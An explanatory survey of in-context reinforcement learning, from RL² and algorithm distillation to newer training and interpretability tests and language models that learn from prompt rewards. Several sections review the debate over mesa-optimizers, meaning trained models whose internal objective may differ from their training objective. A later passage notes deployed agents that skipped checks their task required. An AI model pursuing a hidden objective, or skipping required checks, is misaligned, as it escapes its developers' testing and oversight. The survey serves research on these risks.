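# In-context reinforcement learning and algorithm distillation in transformers

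## Recurrent networks that learn new tasks without weight changes, 2016 to 2020

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement by trial and error that happens inside a model's memory or input while its trained parameters stay fixed. The idea took its modern form in 2016, in small recurrent neural networks that solved slot-machine problems and mazes that were not in their training. Since 2022, researchers have studied it mostly in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. An agent that learns this way can adapt to a task within a few attempts, without retraining. It can also change its behaviour after its developers have finished testing it, which is why the subject interests AI safety researchers. Researchers still disagree about whether such models learn a general procedure for learning or only how to recognise which familiar task they have been given.

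Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one attempt at a task from reset to end, such as a single run through a maze. The agent can learn what reward an action brings only by taking it, so it has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others that might be better.

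In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions. Ordinary training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of experience so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours.

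A recurrent network can store what it learns in its hidden state as well as in its weights. The hidden state is a set of activations that the network updates at every step and feeds into its next computation. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the word "context" for the sequence of states, actions and rewards that an agent has gathered so far in a task. The hidden state serves as a compressed summary of that context. Two copies of a network with identical weights will therefore act differently after different experiences, and an agent can improve at a task without any change to its weights. To do this reliably, the agent needs training on many related tasks, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL.

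### How RL² works

Duan's group treated learning a task as a reinforcement learning problem in its own right, hence the name RL². Training starts with a task drawn at random from a distribution of tasks. Each task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and actions, fixed probabilities for which state follows each action, and fixed rules for rewards. The agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row, a series the group calls a trial.

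At every step, the network receives the new state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a termination flag that equals 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It uses these inputs and its hidden state to compute a new hidden state and the next action. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the hidden state carries over, so the network starts the second episode with whatever it retained from the first. When the trial ends, the procedure clears the hidden state and draws a new task.

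A standard algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, adjusts the weights to increase the agent's expected total reward over a whole trial, with later rewards counting slightly less. This is the "slow" learner, and it needs up to thousands of updates. Any "fast" learner that emerges must run in the activations and has only one trial in which to learn. After training, the weights stay frozen, and only the hidden state changes as the agent meets new tasks.

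Summing reward over the whole trial, rather than over a single episode, gives the agent a reason to explore. In a hypothetical bandit problem, modeled as a slot machine with two arms, each episode is one pull and each trial lasts ten pulls. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, decided by a fair coin toss at the start of each trial. An agent that always pulls A earns 5 per trial. An agent that tries B first earns 10 in half of all trials by staying with B. In the other half, it gets nothing from the first pull, switches to A and earns 4.5 from the remaining nine, so its average across trials is 7.25.

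Both arms give an average reward of 0.5 on a single pull, so an objective that counted one pull at a time would give no reason to try B. Exploration can increase the total reward even when it lowers the expected reward on the first pull. Suppose B's good reward is b instead of 1 and the trial lasts H pulls. Trying B first then gives a higher expected total than always pulling A whenever b is greater than 0.5 + 0.5/H. For ten pulls that threshold is 0.55, and an arm just above it has an expected reward of only about 0.275 on the first pull, compared with A's certain 0.5.

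The network learns this strategy through weight updates. The updates favour networks whose hidden state records the reward from B and whose next action depends on that record, because those networks collect more reward per trial. This holds only if different tasks call for different actions. If A had been the better arm in every trial, a network could have ignored its own history without losing reward.

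### Bandits, random worlds and mazes

Duan and colleagues first tested bandits whose arms give a reward of either 1 or 0. They drew each arm's probability of giving a reward uniformly between 0 and 1. For comparison, they ran algorithms designed for this problem. The Gittins index scores each arm on its record so far and is optimal when the horizon is infinite and later rewards count for less (the experiment used approximations of it). UCB1 adds a bonus for arms the agent has seldom tried. Posterior sampling, usually called Thompson sampling when applied to bandits, randomly draws a hypothesis about the arms in proportion to its probability given the evidence, then chooses the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems.

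| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained RL² network scored slightly higher than the Gittins index. This is plausible because most of the published algorithms are designed to perform well in the very long run, which leaves a little room for improvement in short trials. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored about 25 points lower than the index.

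The network fell short either because it could not represent a better strategy or because the slow algorithm had failed to find one. To find out which, Duan's group trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices in many bandit problems. The trained network matched the Gittins method on new problems. It could therefore carry out a good exploration strategy over hundreds of pulls, and the weak point was learning that strategy from reward. The experiment anticipated algorithm distillation, a 2022 method that trains a model to imitate the record of another learner.

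Results were similar in random worlds with ten states and five actions. When a trial lasted ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2 on average and the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. At 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic variant of posterior sampling. Duan and colleagues attribute RL²'s lead in the short trials to the 140 unknown quantities in such a world, which are far too many to estimate in ten episodes. A network trained for trials of that length can stop trying to estimate them and start exploiting sooner.

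The maze experiment is closer to what most people would call learning a task. The agent saw only a first-person image and had to find a target in a small, randomly generated maze. The layout and target stayed fixed throughout each trial. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.04 for each step. On 1,000 new mazes, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. In larger mazes, which the agent had never trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

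These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs. Even the best agent sometimes failed to retain the target's location and explored again. The agents were trained on trials of two episodes but tested on trials of five. In the small mazes, path lengths rose slightly after the second episode, to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps in episodes three to five, so the agent kept most of its gain but did not improve further. This result is at least as consistent with a skill specific to two-episode trials as with a general ability to learn.

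According to a survey by Hoppmann and Scholz, later experiments found that RL² plays simple bandit problems Bayes-optimally, meaning as well as any agent could with the same prior knowledge. On simulated locomotion and robot manipulation, it improved a little at the start of training and then hardly at all. It handled unfamiliar variants of a simulated running task better than MAML, though, which adapts by changing its weights. Hoppmann and Scholz suggest that RL² probably did better because it adapts quickly, but they say the published results are not enough to settle this.

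A DeepMind group arrived at nearly the same design in the same month. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network with one reinforcement learning algorithm and concluded that its activations had come to implement "a second, quite separate RL procedure". (Their "episode" is what RL² calls a trial.) They were more interested than Duan's group in tasks with hidden structure. In one bandit, nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and an eleventh paid at most 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm paid 5. Given five pulls, the trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the arm that paid 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching through the other ten arms one by one would average 11. However, agents trained on arms with linked payouts did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms, so the learned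 procedure was specialised to its training tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested their network on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one of the places gives a reward much more often. When an unusual transition leads to a reward, an agent acting from habit repeats its first choice, while an agent that plans with a model of the task switches, because the other choice is the more reliable way to the place that gave the reward. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that had trained it does no planning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was not planning either, since a habit-based system with a suitable internal representation of the situation can produce the same choices.

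### Mesa-optimizers and the dispute of 2020

That caution about behaviour and mechanism soon became a safety concern. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, with its own objective. Programmers choose the training objective but do not directly choose the model's, and the two can differ. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would take a test such as a maze with blue doors to tell which.

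RL² is a concrete example of this concern. The network receives reward as one more input number, and nothing in the architecture makes its activations adapt to increase that number. To the extent that they do, it is because adapting this way led to higher reward during training.

Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is an optimizer under this definition. The standard example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, because its designer did the searching. Despite this reservation, Hubinger and colleagues singled out RL² and the DeepMind work as the kind of research that "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers".

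In 2020, researchers argued about these results on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. A widely praised post drew on an interview with Matt Botvinick of the DeepMind team and on the team's later comparison of such networks with the brain's prefrontal cortex. According to this account, learning algorithms emerge spontaneously whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training tasks are similar. The post described this as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards it.

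Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result follows from elementary theory. In a bandit task the agent cannot see which arm is best, so any policy that does well must keep track of past rewards and use them to choose the next arm. Reinforcement learning, when it works, finds such policies. The result was therefore equally predictable whether or not one expected trained networks to contain a search process, so it cannot favour either view. Shah did not dispute that learning takes place in the activations, or object to calling the result a learning algorithm, but put its weight as evidence about internal search at roughly zero.

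The post's author replied that the researchers were experienced in machine learning and had themselves presented the effect as a finding. The author also found it hard to imagine how the RL² maze agent could locate its target so quickly without some kind of search, and added that if the prefrontal cortex works the same way, as the DeepMind team proposed, then the brain, the one highly general learner we know of, already has this feature, which makes it more likely to appear in future systems. Another participant argued that networks trained on bandit tasks do more than repeat the last winning choice, because their activations track the quantities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would need.

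The last of these replies is the most relevant because it concerns the network's internals. But a network can keep good statistics without searching over plans. A memory of where the target was, combined with well-trained navigation habits, would shorten the second run just as well, which weakens the maze argument. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, sided with Shah on the main point and agreed that the experiments showed nothing about the structure of the models. But he argued that some learning inside the network is unavoidable. A weight update can use the reward for an action only after the agent has acted, so if the agent must adjust to the situation before it can act well, the network has to make that adjustment.

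Some of the disagreement was about what counts as search. Shah observed that if any rapid adaptation counts, every capable agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make the hypothesis more or less likely. A commenter proposed a more useful distinction between locating a task, which means working out which of many familiar tasks it is, and learning a task, which means gaining an ability that was absent when training ended. Solving bandit problems is an example of locating. The distinction matters for safety because a guarantee that assumes a system lacks some ability fails if the system can acquire that ability in use.

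Only evidence from inside a network could settle the narrower question, and some now exists. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* describes an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using an algorithm that does no planning. The researchers found representations of plans inside the network, and when they altered them, the agent's actions changed accordingly. The way the plans formed looked much like a search running from both ends at once. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce internal search without anyone building it in, as the more alarmed side in 2020 had supposed. However, the agent was planning in a game it had trained on, not working out a new task from its rewards, so the finding doesn't establish what the bandit and maze networks of 2016 were doing.

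## Algorithm distillation and the dispute over what it learned, 2022

The recurrent networks of 2016 learned to learn from rewards on many tasks. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) obtained a similar ability through imitation alone in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They trained a transformer to predict the actions of agents that were still learning, then gave it new tasks. Its performance improved from one episode to the next while its weights stayed fixed. Algorithm distillation (AD) goes further than the earlier imitation of the Gittins index because the agents it imitates learn by updating their own weights.

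### How the method works

Transformers could already learn policies by imitation. The Decision Transformer learned from recordings of games, and DeepMind's Gato learned from expert demonstrations of many tasks, but neither got better at a new task through its own trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Expert demonstrations show no learning, and recordings of a learning agent show it only over long stretches. The Decision Transformer's Atari experiments used contexts of 10 to 17 steps, although a single game can last thousands.

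Algorithm distillation begins with a source algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that trains a separate agent on each of many related tasks. The researchers save each agent's learning history, which contains all its observations, actions and rewards from its first aimless episodes until it becomes skilled. The history doesn't include the agent's weights, so the agent's learning is visible only as a change in behaviour.

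A transformer then reads a randomly chosen stretch of one history, several episodes long, and predicts each action from what came before it. Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log Pθ(aₙ,ₜ | hₙ,ₜ₋₁, oₙ,ₜ)

Here n indexes the tasks and t the steps. The term a is the action the source agent took, o is what it observed just before, and h is its history up to the previous step. Pθ is the probability that the transformer, with weights θ, gave to that action. The loss adds up a penalty for every recorded action. The penalty grows as the predicted probability shrinks, from about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1.

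An invented example shows why this loss favours modelling the agent's improvement. Suppose a source agent chooses the better of two actions half the time early in training and 90% of the time later on, with both periods equally long. A transformer that ignores the history can do no better than predict a 70% chance of the better action throughout, which gives an average penalty of 0.61. If it can tell from the history which period the agent is in, it can predict 50% and then 90%, and the average penalty falls to 0.51. The better action varies between tasks, so the transformer has to work out which one it is from earlier actions and rewards. Because the agent keeps improving, the best prediction for its next episode is a slightly better policy than the one in the context.

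To test the trained model, the researchers place it in a new task with an empty context. The model takes the actions it predicts, and the resulting observations and rewards enter the context. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. If the model does slightly better than the behaviour in its context, the better behaviour soon fills the context, and its next predictions improve further.

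RL² trains online to maximize reward, whereas AD trains offline on records from other agents, and the transformer receives reward only as one of its inputs. The loss does not favour high reward, so if the original algorithm got worse over time, a transformer that imitated it faithfully would get worse too.

### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

The group wanted tasks that an agent cannot identify by looking, with episodes short enough for several to fit in the context. One was a bandit with ten arms. In Dark Room, the agent knows its own coordinates on a grid but has to find an invisible goal. A harder version has a larger room and a goal that gives a reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be on any of 81 squares, so there are 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, a 3D environment, the agent sees first-person images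 and searches for a hidden platform.

For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps, as a rough upper bound on what AD could achieve. They also trained the same transformer as in AD on expert behaviour only, with equally long contexts, and called this expert distillation (ED). The source algorithms were UCB for the bandit and two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, A3C for the grids and DQN for Watermaze.

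| Environment | Size and length | AD on test tasks | ED on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 10 arms, 100 pulls | Nearly as good as UCB | Well below AD |
| Dark Room | 9 × 9 grid, 20 steps | Matched RL² | Flat or falling |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 × 17 grid, one reward | Matched RL² | Flat or falling |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 × 9 grid, 50 steps | Matched RL² | Slight improvement |
| Watermaze | 3D, 50 steps | Within 13% of RL² | Flat or falling |

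ED was trained only on experts that went straight to the goal, so it had no examples of the searching an agent must do first in a new task. Laskin and colleagues attribute ED's slight improvement in Dark Key-to-Door to the random starting positions, which sometimes put the agent beside the key.

The group also started both models in Dark Room with a context taken from some point in a source agent's training. ED roughly maintained the level of performance in that context. AD improved on it until it was close to optimal, and improved faster when the episodes in the context were better.

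Signs of in-context learning appeared once the model's context held about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four. (Laskin and colleagues name the setting as Dark Room in their text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the figure caption.) The grid tests ran for 1,000 episodes, so by the end almost all of the model's experience had dropped out of its context. One reader on the Alignment Forum concluded that a successful model must by then be working from its memory of one or two good episodes. Unlike an ordinary agent, whose weights retain traces of old experience, an AD model can retain them only through the behaviour still in its context.

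AD also needed less experience than its source algorithms to reach high reward, partly because of how the group prepared the data. A3C ran 100 copies of each agent in parallel, and all of them updated the same weights. The group added each copy's history to the dataset separately, so each history shows a policy improving largely through experience that other copies gathered. A transformer trained to imitate these histories also learns to improve at their pace.

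In another experiment, the group ran A3C with a single copy on 2,048 key-and-door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. A transformer trained on these records learned new tasks much faster than A3C did. Dropping nine episodes in ten makes the recorded learning look ten times as fast, but the transformer still had to learn at that pace from its own experience alone. It probably could because it had already seen thousands of similar tasks, while A3C started each one from scratch. Given enough training, A3C and DQN reached slightly higher scores than the transformer.

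### Marks's objection

Researchers soon disputed how much of AD's success came from familiarity with the tasks. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued on the Alignment Forum that many people had misunderstood the result. AD's tasks were very simple and almost identical to one another. Dark Room, for example, has 81 tasks, which differ only in which of 81 squares contains the goal. Many people had instead imagined an agent that trained on a range of Atari games and then taught itself an unfamiliar one. That would have been good evidence for a fairly general learning algorithm inside the model, and so for a mesa-optimizer.

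Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the centre and two squares up. The agent starts at the centre and wanders until it happens to step on the goal late in the first episode. Its context now contains a reward and the coordinates where the agent received it. In the second episode, the agent can walk there in five steps and stay for the remaining 15, collecting a reward at each step. It needs only one rule: if the context contains a reward, return to where it came from, and otherwise move more or less at random. The agent doesn't have to plan or weigh exploration against exploitation to follow this rule, which is useful only for returning to a fixed place.

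Marks strongly suspected that the AD models had learned roughly this, plus a few refinements. For instance, a model might play badly when its context looked like a beginner's record, or try another part of the room after a failed episode.

ED's failure seems to count against this view, since ED had the same long contexts and could have learned the same rule. Marks answered that ED didn't need this rule to fit its training data, because an expert reaches the goal in every episode and the rewards never distinguish a good place from a bad one. He guessed that ED goes to a goal position from its training data and keeps returning there, whether or not it gets a reward. This fits Laskin and colleagues' explanation that ED's training data contained no exploration. On either account, the comparison shows that the training data must include searching and failure, but not that the model learned a general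 way of improving policies.

Later work supports the narrower conclusion. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the source algorithm with a hand-built teacher. In a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles, the teacher searches until it receives its first reward, then follows the shortest safe path it knows. A transformer trained on this teacher's records collected more reward over successive episodes in new grids. A model can therefore produce the rising curves of in-context learning by imitating a strategy close to the one Marks described, though this doesn't show what the 2022 models were doing.

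### How the objection fares against the other results

The bandit experiment is the hardest result to reconcile with Marks's view. Odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training, while even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in the test. AD still scored nearly as well as UCB, so it had not simply memorised which arms tend to be better. RL² and ED did much worse.

AD's advantage over RL² probably came from UCB itself, which tries every arm and ignores whether its number is odd or even, as a good imitation of UCB also would. RL², by contrast, earned more reward in training by favouring odd arms. AD therefore acquired a procedure that kept working when the distribution of rewards across the arms changed. But UCB is a short rule, and tasks in which even arms were better had made up about 5% of the training data. The experiment leaves open whether AD can acquire a more complicated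 algorithm, or use one on a different kind of problem.

In the key-and-door tasks, the agent has to remember two locations rather than one and visit them in the right order, from a different starting point each time. After training on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks, AD became nearly optimal on tasks it had mostly never seen, which it could not have done by memorising complete tasks. However, if 2,000 tasks are drawn at random, each of the 81 squares holds the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times. Most test tasks were new pairings of familiar positions, and a return rule extended to two locations would solve them.

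Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of key-and-door tasks in training. With 1, 9 or 18 tasks, the models showed no in-context learning on test tasks. With 37, 75 or 151, they improved somewhat but did not perform well. The best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of the total. Variety was evidently necessary, as it would be for any procedure that must work on unseen tasks. But 18 tasks can place the key on at most 18 of the 81 squares, while 1,212 random tasks place it on each square about 15 times on average. The improvement could as easily come from better coverage of the grid as from the emergence of a general learner.

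One reader suggested Watermaze as a counterexample, because its observations are images and its space is much larger. Marks replied that the return rule works there too. Recognising a place from an image is harder than reading coordinates, but the model can learn that skill in its weights during training. In a new maze task, it still has only one location to discover.

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) raised a related concern about goals scattered at random over a grid. If the training goals were on the black squares of a chessboard, an agent could reach a goal on a white square by interpolating between routes it had already learned. They therefore placed training goals mostly near the centre and test goals mostly near the edges. A version of AD that also received information about safety costs still adapted in the grid, though more slowly and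 weakly than the group's own method. In simulated robot navigation, it reached the goal more often over time, but its safety costs did not fall. Some of what AD learns carries over to less familiar positions, but the task is still to find a hidden goal in a space the agent has already learned to cross.

None of these experiments tested AD on a different kind of task. Marks had said it would be convincing if a model trained only on Dark Room learned, in context, to collect keys and unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues instead trained models on some key-and-door tasks and tested them on others. They also looked inside some of their models and found that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its context, reached back across several episodes. Both a general learner and a model that looked up where it last received a reward would need to do this.

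Neel Nanda included the question of how AD models work in *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems in interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. He proposed training a small AD model and working out its algorithm, and directed readers to Marks's arguments about how people might overinterpret the AD paper. Moeini and colleagues still called it a hypothesis that such networks run a reinforcement learning algorithm internally, though one with theoretical support.

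### A proof of concept for mesa-optimizers?

In the comments on a separate Alignment Forum post linking to the paper, one reader drew a stronger conclusion. They called the model a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimizer and took it as evidence that current architectures could easily end up with objectives other than the ones they were trained for. The same reader noted that the group had deliberately trained the model to pick up improvement across episodes. The model also showed no sign of giving up reward in early episodes to gain more later, which would have been more worrying.

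Another reader suggested that AD supports the claim that a model trained to imitate agents can behave like one, but not the claim that a model trained as a useful tool will suddenly develop an agent inside it.

AD does illustrate one part of the concern well. It was trained to predict accurately, yet the finished model behaved as if it were seeking reward, because the agents it imitated had done so. Whether it was a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, depends on whether it searched internally. A model can return to a remembered square without searching. The bandit model is a stronger candidate, since UCB scores each arm and picks the highest, but a network could reproduce UCB's choices without calculating those scores.

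One comment on Marks's post resembled Rohin Shah's 2020 argument. The commenter already expected generative models to be able to simulate agents, including crude learning agents, so even a clear demonstration that AD had learned a good reinforcement learning algorithm would have done little to change their mind.

### The forecast about capabilities

Marks also predicted that in-context reinforcement learning would matter little in practice, and expected the resulting capabilities to be "a rounding error" compared with those from ordinary training. A model that learns in context can use only the experience in its context. One successful episode is enough in Dark Room, but in a large environment with random events, the agent has to see similar situations many times to estimate what usually follows, and its earlier observations keep dropping out of the context.

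About two years later, another reader asked whether longer context windows had changed this forecast. Marks stood by it, writing that extra computation at inference time might matter a lot, but that methods resembling in-context reinforcement learning did not seem an especially efficient way to use it.

Language-model agents now commonly keep a record of earlier attempts in their context, so memory limits them less severely than it limited the 2022 models. But more experience in the context does not guarantee learning from reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards barely changed how much the models improved. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) addresses Marks's comparison more directly by studying context updates and weight updates in deployed agents. Retained experience saved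 the agents some repeated exploration but could also lead them to skip checks that the current task required.

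## Later methods and tests of what the models learn, 2023 to 2026

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate a learning agent's next action, including its mistakes. From 2023, researchers tried training targets closer to the behavior they wanted from the finished model. They also began comparing trained models with exact definitions of learning and asking whether ordinary language models could learn from rewards in a prompt.

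### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the optimal action for a task instead of the source algorithm's next action. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) takes as input the agent's current state and a set of interactions from the same task, which can come from any policy, even a random one. For training, the researchers either know the optimal action or find it by running an ordinary learning algorithm on the task.

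Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tasks:

L(θ) = −Σⱼ log Mθ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

Here a* is the best action in state s, Dⱼ is the first j interactions, and Mθ is the probability the transformer gives to a*. Summing over j trains the transformer to predict a* from few interactions as well as many.

The trained model explores even though its loss contains no term for exploration. Suppose a context holds a few pulls of a two-armed bandit, and arm B is the better arm in 70% of the training tasks that produce such a context. The loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.3. The model draws its action from these probabilities, so it pulls B 70% of the time. Posterior sampling also pulls B 70% of the time, because B is the better arm in 70% of the hypotheses it draws. The two probabilities are equal when the context is empty, and they concentrate on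 one arm as evidence builds up.

This equivalence assumes unlimited training data and a transformer flexible enough to represent the right probabilities. Real models only approximate it. Still, in bandits with five arms, DPT given a fixed set of past pulls chose as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average so far. When it collected its own data, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms.

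In another experiment, the arms' rewards depended on shared hidden quantities, so each pull also gave information about other arms. DPT matched an algorithm designed for this structure, although its training data came from an algorithm that ignored the structure. An AD model that faithfully imitated that source algorithm would have ignored the structure as well.

DPT's drawback is that someone has to find the best action for every training task. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded data but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning objectives. Q-learning estimates the total future reward from each action, and the agent then prefers actions with high estimates. On more than 150 datasets from grid worlds and simulated physical control, these objectives outperformed AD by about 30% on average. In XLand-MiniGrid,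 a harder grid environment, they doubled AD's performance. Making the value estimates more conservative improved results further in almost every setting.

The gain makes sense because AD's loss gives no extra weight to high reward. But a higher score does not show whether the model has learned a more general procedure.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the RL² approach at a much larger scale. The team used reinforcement learning to train an agent with a transformer memory in a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. With its weights fixed, the agent solved unfamiliar hand-designed tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

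### Do the trained models sample from a posterior?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models behave as the theory behind DPT predicts. They derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet in the bandit problems they studied.

The first is that equivalent evidence must lead to the same choices. In a simple bandit, only the number of times the agent has pulled each arm and the arm's total reward matter, so rewards of 0, 1 and 1 from an arm should have the same effect as 1, 1 and 0. Chen's group sorted the interactions in each context from lowest reward to highest and checked whether the model's action probabilities changed on average. In a second version of the test, they kept the order but replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same total.

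The other condition is that a sampler must not expect its own beliefs to shift on average:

E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ)

Here π is the probability of choosing action a, Dₙ is a context of n interactions, and Dₙ₊ₘ is the same context followed by m interactions that the model generates. Different continuations may raise or lower the probability of an action, but the changes must average to zero, a condition called the martingale property. For example, a reasoner who expects to be 80% confident after seeing more evidence should already be 80% confident.

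The second test requires reward predictions, which plain DPT does not make, so Chen's group built two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, so its training resembles AD's.

All three models failed every test of equivalent evidence. DPT′ also failed every test for shifting beliefs, and GDPT failed all but two. Yet in bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT lost almost exactly as much reward to wrong choices as Thompson sampling did. So a model can make decisions about as good as a posterior sampler's even if it isn't a posterior sampler.

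The tests show that the deviations are systematic but not that they are large, because with 5,000 samples per test even a slight average difference is statistically significant. The altered contexts were also unusual. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, the replacement rewards varied almost twice as widely as those in training. This would not affect an ideal sampler, but a model could approximate posterior sampling well on ordinary contexts and still fail these tests. Versions of DPT and DPT′ that could not detect order still failed when the rewards changed, so sensitivity to order does not fully explain the failures.

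The belief test is also biased against DPT′. This model learns to predict the best arm's reward, so when it simulates pulling any arm, it generates a reward typical of an arm that really is the best. Such rewards are too high on average for an arm that only might be the best, and adding them to the context would shift even an ideal model's beliefs. GDPT learns from the rewards of ordinary pulls, so its failures on the test are better evidence.

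These results don't contradict the theory, which assumes ideal conditions. The models had only four layers, and the group trained them on a finite set of tasks. Larger models might come closer to what the theory predicts.

### What a transformer can compute and what training finds

A model that is not a posterior sampler could still run some other learning algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out the updates of two standard methods, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA describes each combination of state and action by a list of features φ, and estimates its future reward as w·φ, where w is a list of adjustable numbers. After n steps, it makes this update:

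w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ [rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ] φᵢ

The term in brackets compares the agent's estimate before a step with the reward r it then received plus its estimate of later rewards. If the step went better than estimated, the estimate for that state and action rises. The constant α sets the size of the update, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

The layer's input has one column for each step, containing its features, the next step's features and the reward. A final column contains w. Attention scores each step against the final column, then adds up information from the steps in proportion to their scores. Liang and Lai wrote down weights that make the score equal the bracket and the information equal αφᵢ, so the layer's output is exactly the updated w. Because w is part of the context, it can change while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

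This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liang and Lai trained the layer to copy a SARSA teacher's updates and proved that training reaches suitable weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, training also succeeded when the parts of the layer that mattered started from small random values. After training on 5,000 random tasks, the layer closely tracked its teacher on 100 new ones.

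But the training gave the layer the correct update every time, and ordinary code turned the new w into actions. AD and DPT learn from examples of actions, not from such updates. The proof therefore shows that a transformer can run such an algorithm, but not that AD or DPT training produces one. It also depends on a linear form of attention. When Liang and Lai tried a single layer with one head of softmax attention, the standard form in transformers, it did not match the teacher.

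### Language models with rewards in the prompt

A pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than these small transformers. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could already learn from rewards without special training. In each round, the prompt contained the task, the model's earlier answers, a numerical reward for each answer or step, and an instruction either to try something completely different or to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In one version the two instructions alternated, and in another the model chose between them.

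One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 produced the answers and supplied the rewards, scoring each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to still make 24. After 50 attempts, the alternating version solved 90% of 100 problems. Choosing the best of many independent answers solved 49%, while Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its own attempts, solved 47% and 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100 with the new method and 83 with Self-Refine.

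These figures use the best attempt so far, which favours prompting the model to vary its answers. To check for this effect, Song's group tested a version in which they only asked the model for different answers and showed it no rewards. This version did significantly worse, but it also lacked the instruction to build on good attempts, so the missing rewards may not explain the whole difference. Performance also fell when the group set every reward to zero, or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

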